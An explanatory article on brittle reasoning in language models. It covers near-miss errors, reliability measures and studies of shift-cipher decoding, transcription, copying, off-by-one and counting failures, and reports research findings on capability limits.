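# Brittle Reasoning in Language Models: Near-Miss Errors, Reliability and Deployment

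## What it means for a model's reasoning to be brittle

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use language models to answer questions, write software and do mathematics. A model's reasoning is brittle when the model fails on some inputs that look no harder than the ones it gets right.

Two events of November 2026 show how much models' successes and failures can differ in difficulty. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge had found it by working with the company's model, Claude. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof by computer, as described in *Lean verification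 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the 24th, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity’s First Exam*, a set of elementary questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had missed it within four tries, so the mug question shows the kind of thing models can still fail on but not how often they fail.

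The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Users can often work around jaggedness alone. For example, someone who learns that a model cannot count objects in pictures can stop asking it to. Brittleness is harder to work around because the model may count correctly in one picture but fail on another that looks no harder.

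### How a model arrives at an answer

Text enters a model as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. "Miscounting", for instance, might enter as "mis", "count" and "ing". The model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A much simpler step, sampling, then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

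Suppose a model has written "The parcel arrives on" and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 90%, "Wednesday" 7% and "Monday" 3%. Sampling will produce "Wednesday" about one time in fourteen. Developers can change these odds with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the chance of "Wednesday" drops to about 0.6%, and as T approaches zero the chance of the most likely token approaches 100%. A low temperature makes the output more consistent without making it any more correct. If the parcel actually arrives on Wednesday, this model will almost always get the day wrong at a low temperature.

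The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in the first stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model receives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, the feedback can depend on whether the answer is correct. After training, the basic procedure for producing an answer has no separate step for checking a sum or looking up a date. Developers have to add one, for example by connecting the model to a calculator or a search engine.

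Much of the recent progress comes from letting models write more before they answer. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues from, so a long problem can become a series of shorter ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work this way. By July 2025, such models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

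The experts' report uses a riddle to compare a model without a chain of thought to a reasoning model. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then explained how each line fitted, including the darkness (the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee). The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. However, its chain of thought included a claim that the pencil and the candle fit well, supported by a reason that counts against them. A written chain of steps is therefore not a proof, even when the answer is right, and reasoning models can also fail by producing irrelevant or repetitive chains.

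### Accuracy, reliability and the near miss

A model's usual score is its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right across a set of questions. This average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. For example, two systems might each attempt the same ten questions many times. The first gets nine questions right on every run (a run is one attempt at one input) and always misses the tenth. The second gets each question right on 90% of its runs. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but only the first system's user can avoid the errors by sending the tenth question to somebody else, because the second system can fail on any question.

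Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each question, they take p, the share of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all questions. The system with one fixed blind spot scores 1 because each p is either 1 or 0. The system that is right nine times in ten on every question scores 0.8², or 0.64. A system that failed every question on every run would also score 1, so this consistency score alone does not measure reliability.

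Reliability has two parts. The first is how dependably a system is right across repeated runs and across variants, which are reworded or renumbered versions of a question that the same method solves. The second is how well people can foresee and limit the system's failures. Kelly and colleagues consider only the first part, whether a model produces correct outputs consistently. Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering, include both. On their view, a very capable system can be unreliable, and a modest one can be highly reliable within its limits.

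Brittleness also has a narrower technical sense. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of the total variation in whether a model's answers are right or wrong that comes from changing questions without altering their meaning. A model that got the coffee mug question wrong however it was phrased would not be brittle on that question in this sense, but it would be in the wider sense if it could count the mugs in similar pictures.

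Many brittle failures are near misses, which are wrong outputs that differ from the right one in a small part or follow a plausible but wrong method. Three invented cases show the range.

A traveller gives a model a list of departure times, 07:10, 07:40, 08:05, 08:30, 08:55, 09:20 and 09:50, and asks for the fifth. The model answers 09:20, which is the sixth, though it would be number 5 if the list were numbered from zero.

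A puzzle-setter moves every letter of a sentence one place forward in the alphabet, which gives "uif hpbu mfbwft bu ojof". The model decodes it as "the boat leaves at nine", but the second word is "goat". Every other letter is right, and most people would expect "boat" in that sentence more than "goat".

A clinic treated 10 patients in spring, of whom 9 recovered, and 90 in autumn, of whom 45 recovered. When asked for the overall recovery rate, the model averages 90% and 50% and reports 70%. It calculates that average correctly, but it should have added up the patients instead of averaging the percentages. In total, 54 of the 100 patients recovered, so the rate is 54%.

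### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People who complain that language models are unpredictable may mean quite different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Calling a model's reasoning brittle may mean that the same input gives different answers on different runs. Sampling is an obvious cause, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry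 out tasks. They ran each model five times on each task, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on some of the runs.

Brittleness can also mean that a model succeeds on one input and fails on a similar one. A customer-service agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but mishandle "end my plan". *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that the stronger models cope well with surface rewording, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to paraphrase still varied considerably between models. Researchers can easily confuse sensitivity to wording with variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so some of the changes they recorded might have happened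 without any rewording. They therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

A model's reasoning may also be called brittle because nothing in a wrong answer warns the reader. A model's stated confidence can provide that warning, and it can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attached "90% sure" to every answer, and was right 90% of the time, would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, because its user would know that one answer in ten was wrong but not which one. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on a broader set of assistant tasks,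 where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

A model can be unpredictable in one of these senses and entirely steady in another. If the clinic's model reports 70% on every run, even when someone rewords the question, this consistency will make the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

### Why near misses get through

Users notice an obvious failure, such as a blank page, an error message or a paragraph of nonsense, and they try again or do the work by hand. A near miss, however, looks like a correct answer. The departure time is on the list, the decoded sentence is good English, and the recovery rate lies between the two seasonal rates, as it should. To find the mistake, the user has to redo some of the work that the model was supposed to save.

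Readers often judge a model's answer by features that stay the same when a figure is off by one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for software developers, the most common frustration with AI tools was solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 45% of developers named it, while The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports 66%, though both rank it first. A near miss is fairly easy to recover from in software, since a programmer can run the code, and an almost-right program that needs one repaired line may be worth a lot more than no program.

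The harm a near miss does depends little on how small the error looks. A wrong digit may be harmless in a draft but sends the wrong sum in a payment. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations that Rabanser and colleagues recorded in simulated customer service. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and some are catastrophic.

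### Brittleness among other reasoning failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on where models' reasoning goes wrong and sorts it by kind of reasoning and kind of failure. Embodied reasoning concerns the physical world, for example whether a stack of objects will stand. The rest is either informal, like everyday intuitive judgments, or formal, like logic, arithmetic and code. Fundamental failures stem from how developers build and train models, and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain. Robustness issues are cases where performance looks adequate but proves unstable under minor changes.

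In Song and colleagues' survey, brittleness falls mainly under robustness issues, but near misses appear throughout the categories. The survey classes miscounting as a fundamental failure, and the research it reviews attributes miscounting to several causes, including the division of text into tokens. A model that receives "miscounting" as three tokens does not receive its eleven letters individually. Mistakes in mathematical word problems count as a limitation of that domain when the structure of the problem is new, and as a robustness issue when only the names or numbers have changed. Song and colleagues note that the categories overlap, since many fundamental failures appear as instability. Their definition of a failure also fits near misses slightly awkwardly, because it requires a response to "significantly diverge" from logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. A train time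 given as 09:20 instead of 08:55 hardly diverges as text, but the error still causes the traveller to miss the train.

One result in the survey, from 2024, shows that human ideas of difficulty can be a poor guide to a model's errors. Models of that time could often identify the first digit of a product but not the last, even though the last is easier to work out. The last digit of 347 × 68, for example, depends only on 7 × 8, while the first depends on the size of the whole product. Much of the survey's evidence comes from models of that generation, such as GPT-4, and is now out of date as a measure of how often models fail. When Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models in 2026, the best five answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers across all 18 involved visual perception.

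## Decoding text and getting a likelier word

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back by the same number of places. With a shift of three, VWDC decodes to STAZ, because V goes back to S, W to T, D to A, and C past A to Z. STAZ is not a word, and a language model may work out all four letters correctly and then answer STAY.

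A simple cipher has one right decoding, which a few lines of code would find every time. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) nevertheless predicted that models would do better on deterministic tasks like this when the right answer was a likely piece of text. It argued that learning to predict internet text teaches a model which strings of words are common, whatever else it learns. It also predicted that the likelihood of the input would matter, but less. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, behaved as predicted. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), it decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

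### How STAY can beat STAZ

Bayes' rule shows how a familiar word can win against a correct calculation. The rule combines how probable each answer was beforehand with how well each one explains the evidence, which here is the letters that the model wrote in its steps:

P(STAY | steps) / P(STAZ | steps) = [P(STAY) / P(STAZ)] × [P(steps | STAY) / P(steps | STAZ)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose STAY is 1,000 times more likely than STAZ as a piece of text, and each step goes wrong 5% of the time, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other 25 letters. The steps have produced S, T, A and Z. The first three letters fit both words equally well, so they cancel out. The fourth step gives Z 95% of the time if the hidden word is STAZ, but only 0.2% of the time if it is STAY (5% split evenly among 25 wrong letters).

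The steps therefore favour STAZ by 0.95 to 0.002, or 475 to 1. But STAY was 1,000 times as likely to begin with, so it is still about twice as likely as STAZ.

Small changes to these invented numbers can reverse the result. If each step went wrong only 1% of the time, the steps would favour STAZ by 2,475 to 1, and STAZ would win. The number of differing letters matters even more. With the original numbers, a rival that differs from STAZ in two letters has to overcome odds of 475 × 475, or about 226,000 to 1. So when a wrong word wins, it will usually be a near miss that differs from the right answer by very few letters.

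Someone who didn't trust their own decoding might reasonably think this way, since most hidden messages are ordinary English. The calculation describes how a system would behave if its steps were slightly unreliable and it had a strong prior toward common words, whether or not it applies Bayes' rule internally.

### The shift-cipher experiments

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for this behaviour in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They built seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens each, so that differences in tokens would not distort the comparison. They used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each string was as text, then sorted the strings into five bins, from words like "mariner" and "shrines" at the top to nonsense like "xcbrouw" at the bottom. They encoded the strings with all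 25 possible shifts and gave GPT-4 100 strings from each bin at each shift, running each string once at temperature zero.

GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts when it had to answer immediately. Its average accuracy rose to 32% when it wrote out the decoding letter by letter. The benefit disappeared when the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place.

At a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 26% on the least likely strings and 70% on the most likely. Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the steps with the final answers. The table gives their counts for two of the shifts, out of 100 strings in each row.

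| Strings | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Least likely | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Likeliest | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Least likely | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all seven steps right equally often for likely and unlikely strings, 16 times in 100. The gap between 26% and 70% seems to come mostly from the last stage, when the model turned its letters into an answer. (Some of the gap could have another source, since the faulty chains for common words may have contained fewer wrong letters.)

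The pull towards likely text corrects mistakes in the steps when the right answer is a common word. For example, if the steps give S, T, A, Z but the hidden word is STAY, the model answers STAY. The pull also introduces mistakes when the steps are right but the hidden word is less common than a similarly spelled word. Both effects appear at a shift of four. Joining the letters from GPT-4's steps would have scored 26% on the likeliest strings and 21% on the least likely, whereas GPT-4's final answers scored 53% and 8%.

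Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's answers were generally less accurate than its joined-up letters would have been. In the table, however, this is true in only one of the four rows, the one for the least likely strings at a shift of four. In the other three rows, the model gained more from rescues than it lost.

A model's pull toward likelier words can often help when it decodes ordinary prose. It is more likely to cause errors in surnames, part numbers, passwords and deliberate misspellings, because the right answer often resembles a more common string.

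### Familiar shifts and miscounted letters

Accuracy depended on the shift as well as on the likelihood of the answer. GPT-4's accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest because it moves each letter as far as possible from its starting point in either direction. People on internet forums use this shift to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, which makes it by far the most common one in online text. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised some of the links between coded and plain text at this shift, which gave it another way to reach the answer when its steps went wrong. This would explain why it recovered from faulty steps more often at 13 than at four.

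Accuracy also depended on the size of the shift, falling as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovering at the highest shifts. Moving a letter back 25 places has the same result as moving it forward one place, and GPT-4 seems to have used the shorter route. But it sometimes confused the two directions. With a shift of 22, the coded letter Y stands for C, which is 22 places back or 4 places forward. Going 4 places back gives U instead. At least some of GPT-4's errors followed this pattern. At shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues found peaks in the letters it wrote at both the right shift, n, and 26 − n, the shift that this confusion produces.

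These influences might have been hard to tell apart, because a shift of one, for example, is both common and easy. Prabhakar and colleagues put them into a single statistical model and found that the likelihood of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of places shifted all had significant effects.

GPT-4's errors were not due to an inability to subtract, since its score was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with lists of numbers. Using numbers removed the need to know the alphabet, but it also removed any familiar word that the answer could drift towards. When the researchers kept the letters and told GPT-4 each one's position in the alphabet, accuracy improved but still peaked at a shift of 13. They concluded that GPT-4 was reasoning, though noisily and with help from memory, but what brittle answers reveal is still debated.

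### What the first reasoning models overcame

None of those three models was a reasoning model, and newer systems have long since replaced them. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the preview some of the tests from their earlier paper, *Embers of Autoregression*.

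On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also did better with likely answers when it translated from Pig Latin, reversed lists of words, or swapped certain words with the ones before them. It wrote more tokens before answering when the answer was unlikely, which suggests that those cases were harder for it.

o1 had largely overcome a related weakness, which is doing worse on rarer tasks. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100% on the first-letter version and 99.9% on the second-letter version. Differences can be hard to detect when scores are this high, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When they asked o1 to sort words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also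 compared decoding text with a shift of 13 and with the much rarer shift of 12. o1 did about equally well on both when the answers were very likely, but better with 13 when they were less likely.

Two studies from early 2025 tested models of that time. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to decode 25 English texts and 25 made of nonsense words. With letters shifted by three, six and nine places, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. Sometimes its steps were right but its final answer was wrong, as in the STAZ example. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the encoded forms of certain English words. That is plausible for a shift of three, which appears in many tutorials, but less so for six or nine, where a general tendency to produce real words seems a better explanation.

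In *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), models had the harder task of working out the cipher from three examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45% right and o1 got 41%. The models often replaced a word with a synonym. A few wrong letters would hardly ever turn a word into a synonym, so the models had probably decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from context. To make guessing harder, Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on them fell from 59% to 25%.

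### Whether current models still do this

We don't yet know whether the leading models of 2026 still decode likely text better than unlikely text, because the studies above all used models released by early 2025 and no comparable result for newer models settles the question. The closest recent evidence comes from *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026), in which small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models were given strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced each one. Every shift was an equally good answer, but each model consistently favoured some over others. This shows a bias when the text offers no evidence, but not how often that bias would override good evidence, and the largest models may behave differently.

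The STAY calculation gives some reason to expect improvement, because as each step becomes more reliable, a word has to be more common to displace the right answer. Models that can run code can also avoid the problem altogether. But o1's results on the harder tasks show that an effect can disappear on an easy test and remain on harder ones.

Transcription provides the clearest recent evidence. Many organisations now use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to transcribe images of documents. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered but the print kept clear. A faithful system should transcribe "prbolem" as written, but many wrote "problem".

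Lee and colleagues examined the mistakes each system made on scrambled English words. GPT-5.4-mini restored the original word in 24% of its mistakes, and olmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents, did so in 59%. Gemini-3-Flash and two traditional programs that recognise characters without a language model never did. Mistakes were fairly rare. GPT-5.4-mini got 3.4% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored fewer than 1% of all the scrambled words.

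Results from one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fit the Bayesian account well. When Lee and colleagues asked it to read a single highlighted word, it restored the original word 4.9% of the time if they had scrambled the letters and 6.0% of the time if they had substituted similar-looking ones. It never did so when they had replaced the letters at random, leaving no similarly spelled familiar word. It restored up to 10% of short scrambled words, but none with eight letters or more. Measurements of its internal attention showed more weight on a scrambled word than on the same word spelled normally, so the model had not simply overlooked the odd spelling.

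The altered words also caused errors in the words around them. On clean pages, Gemini-3-Flash and another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, both misread 0.35% of words. On pages with scrambled words, the error rate on the unaltered words rose to 1.2 times that level for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.3 times for Qwen3.5-4B, a difference that a test on clean pages alone would have missed.

One weakness of the study is that its instructions for transcribing the document did not specify whether to keep misspellings. A model that wrote "problem" may have done what most users would want. A historian or a lawyer would want the original spellings, and may not be able to recover them from the corrected text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that vision-language models corrected some spelling errors in historical documents from Uruguay and left others alone, so a reader cannot tell which spellings are original.

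Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how much of this comes from a sense of likely text. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the language ability of a small vision-language model. The strengthened model failed to read 11 of 50 printed non-words, compared with 4 of 50 for a version with a weaker sense of language, and it turned "PEAEC" into "peace", which supports the Bayesian account. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs on Ancient Greek and Arabic. Altering the letters raised the models' character error rates by between 11 and 42 percentage points, and those of the traditional programs by no more than about 6. But the paper cautions that the models may just be bad at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters. It also checked how probable the models' errors were without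 the image. In Greek, olmOCR-2's whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than its ordinary misreadings did, as one would expect of guesses, but the opposite was true for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Copying and replacing words

Copying ought to be easier than decoding, because the right answer is already in the model's input. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, as well as random keys like those computers use to log in. The models sometimes wrote a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage, and sometimes kept writing past the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, reproduced only 56% of the contract passages exactly, though it also had to find the right clause and put it into a set format.

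In the mid-passage errors, the right token was typically a close second to the wrong one. This resembles the choice between STAZ and STAY, but models do not always choose the more common string. In one random key, a model changed "IPv" to "Ipv", though "IPv" is, if anything, more familiar from internet terms such as IPv4.

Tests with repetitive strings point to a different cause. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. In one experiment, the researchers repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped some of the tokens at random. The models did worse when more of the pattern was left intact. If they had been drifting towards likely text, they should have smoothed over the flips and copied the unbroken patterns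 well. Wen and colleagues think that a model keeps its place by matching the last few tokens it wrote against the input, and that this fails in a repetitive string because the same few tokens appear in many places.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also found that leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, too few or none at all. Random strings are extremely unlikely as text, so these results are evidence against a general tendency for models to produce likelier text when copying.

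Models can also change words that they should have left alone. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) gave seven models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, texts made of random words and rules for replacing some of them. He separated three kinds of error: losing the place in the text, making the wrong replacement, and changing a word that no rule covered. He also describes Dipankar Sarkar's analysis of answers that kept the text's line structure, from an older model, GPT-4o mini. Of the words that the model changed when no rule covered them, 95% became a replacement word from one of the rules, although those words were no likelier than any others in a text of random words. In 66% of the answers with such changes, every required replacement was correct, so a check of only those replacements would have found nothing wrong.

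## Off-by-one errors and mixed-up variables

A model has to keep track of where it is when it copies or decodes a text, counts, looks up items by position, or follows the variables in a program.

To count, a model has to add one to a running total exactly once for each item and stop at the right point. People get the end points wrong too. A hotel guest who arrives on the 3rd and leaves on the 7th stays four nights but is there on five dates.

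Indexing, or finding an item by its position, also depends on a convention. Python, like many programming languages, numbers list items from zero. A model that confuses this with everyday numbering will return an item next to the correct one, as with the 09:20 train.

Binding means keeping track of which value belongs to which name. Suppose a program sets a to 3 and b to 8, and later swaps them. The text "a = 3" is still there after the swap, so a model that copies the value written beside the name will answer 3 instead of 8. To get the current value, the model has to follow every later change or write down the new values as it goes.

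### A loop traced by hand

The Python program below simulates a shop that starts with ten items and sells one on day 1, two on day 2 and so on.

```
stock = 10
sold = 0
for day in range(1, 4):
    stock = stock - day
    sold = sold + day
print(stock)
```

The expression range(1, 4) produces 1, 2 and 3, but not 4, so the loop runs three times. The table gives the values after each pass. Its last row shows the extra pass that someone would add by mistakenly including 4.

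| Day | Stock | Sold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 (misread) | 0 | 10 |

The program prints 4, but a model that included day 4 would report 0. Every subtraction in its trace would be correct, and stock and sold would still add up to ten in every row, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. If the next line of the program ordered more goods whenever the stock ran out, the model would also predict an order that never happens.

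A binding error in the same program produces a different near miss. The model might run the loop three times and fill in both columns correctly, but then report 6, the value of "sold".

### Errors in simulated code execution

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on this kind of tracing: DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. The 427 short Python programs came from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five edge cases (such as an empty list or the largest allowed number) and two invalid inputs that the models were supposed to recognise as such. The models had to write out their steps and state the result. Over 20,496 runs, their success rates ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the problem set and the type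 of input.

The researchers read the failed traces and sorted them into nine categories. The table shows the total for each category across the ordinary inputs and edge cases.

| Type of error | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 48% |
| Indexing | 127 | 9% |
| Misreported final output | 116 | 8% |
| Skipped statements | 113 | 8% |
| Unchecked facts or faulty logic | 99 | 7% |
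| Misread input | 97 | 7% |
| Control flow (conditions and loops) | 89 | 6% |
| Misjudged built-in function | 55 | 4% |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2% |

Indexing errors occurred in fewer than 1% of runs on valid inputs, but similar errors also appear in other categories. For example, Gemini counted 96 items in a list of 100, which the researchers classed as a computation error, and DeepSeek continued a loop when it should have stopped, which they classed as a control flow error. They give no separate total for off-by-one errors.

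In one indexing error, Claude misread the direction of the loop range(-11, 0, -1), where the three numbers are the start, the stopping point and the step. Counting down from −11 leads away from 0, so Python does not run the loop. Claude expected eleven passes and listed −11, −10 and so on up to −1, which is what a step of 1 would have given.

In misreported outputs, the model's steps were right but its final answer was wrong. Gemini correctly worked out that a program would produce "aaayyyaba", but when joining the letters it swapped the last two and wrote "aaayyyaab". The error resembles writing STAY after decoding STAZ, but a pull towards likely text is a less obvious explanation here because neither string is a familiar word. Of the 116 misreported outputs, 49 came from edge cases in HumanEval+, the easier set. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that on simpler programs the models may complete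 the steps but misreport the result, whereas on harder ones the reasoning itself goes wrong.

The programs the models got wrong were simpler on average than the ones they got right, scoring 2.8 against 4.1 on a standard measure of how many paths a program can take. The number of lines made no significant difference. The inputs mattered more, since edge cases caused nearly twice as many failures as ordinary inputs.

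Abdollahi and colleagues also tried to repair 439 of the computation errors. They calculated the right value in Python, then gave it to the model with the correct part of its trace. This fixed 258 of them. In some of the other cases, the model did not use the value properly or made a new mistake. The repair also required people to find the error first. All four models are now more than a year old. A model that can run Python does not need to trace a program itself.

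### One sentence too early or too late

Off-by-one errors also occur when a model has to locate a passage in a long document. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested six models on a transcript of a four-hour session of the US House of Representatives, which gave start and end times in milliseconds for each of its 2,772 sentences. The models received quotations of one to ten sentences and had to give the start and end times of each quotation. An answer was off by one if it started or finished exactly one sentence too early or too late. An ordinary search program would find word-for-word quotations more cheaply and accurately, so McCammon used them mainly as a baseline for quotations with altered wording.

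When the quotation came after the transcript, the kind of error depended on the size of the model. The smallest models often missed the passage altogether. Mid-sized models missed it less often but gave more off-by-one answers, and the largest gave fewer off-by-one answers and more exact ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got between 3% and 11% exactly right, depending on the length of the quotation, while GPT-5 got between 89% and 97%.

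This progression appeared consistently only when the quotation came last, so that the model had to read the whole transcript before it knew what to look for. With the quotation first, off-by-one answers were less common and did not form a separate stage. Where the progression does occur, it may make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a clip that starts one sentence late still sounds like the right speech. (Whether such an answer deserves partial credit depends on what the clip is for.)

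The layout of the transcript could matter as much as the model. McCammon tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. In the best layout, where the quotation came first and each sentence came before its times, the model got 91% exactly right and 5% off by one. In the worst layout, where the quotation came last and the times came before each sentence, it got 39% exactly right and 37% off by one. Switching from the worst layout to the best made 90% of the off-by-one answers exact. Allowing the model to reason also raised its accuracy in the worst layout, from 37% in a repeat test without reasoning to between 71% and 77%.

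The worst layout, which puts the times before each sentence, may make a binding error more likely. The numbers right after a sentence belong to the next one, so a model that matched a sentence with the numbers following it would be off by exactly one. McCammon did not test this explanation.

Even GPT-5 got one single-sentence quotation wrong on all three runs in the best layout, and at least one of those answers was off by one sentence. It got the same quotation right on all three runs in another layout.

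### Counting until the model loses count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting alone. They gave models a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were, starting with one letter and adding one each time. The models could not use tools. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

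Of the 205 models tested, every one whose limit could be established eventually lost count. The median counting capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96, though both now have successors. These capacities are tiny compared with the amount of text the models can accept. Between the earliest and latest models, the median counting capacity grew 1.6-fold while the median input limit grew about 80-fold.

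Models usually made a few isolated slips before they reached their limit. Accuracy then fell from above 80% to below 20% over a short range, typically about a tenth of the capacity. Dai and Fan repeated the test around the limit on ten models. Each model's limit stayed fairly stable, but the lengths it got wrong varied between repeats.

Many of the wrong answers beyond the limit were near misses. Some were off by between one and five, and others by a round number, usually 50 or 100, as if the model had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the count. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, gave 197 for a row of 297, and 32 of its 47 errors beyond the limit were exactly 100 too low. The model made the same error when it had to write the number in words, so the error did not come from writing the digits of the final answer. It may have arisen earlier, in the chain of thought.

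How far a model could count also depended on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by the section sign, §. A general counting procedure would not be affected by the punctuation between items. Still, results varied much more between models than between symbols, and the models' ranking stayed mostly the same whichever symbols were used.

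Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They argue that a written note such as "50 so far" helps little when the letters are identical, because nothing in the text shows which letter was the fiftieth. Wen and colleagues suspected that models have a similar difficulty when copying repetitive strings.

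Reasoning helped much more when the models could write down what they needed to remember. In another test, a binding task, the models tracked four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer series, and the median improvement across all 13 was 4.6-fold, compared with 1.07-fold for counting. A note such as "the key is now in the red box" remains useful because the key and the box have names.

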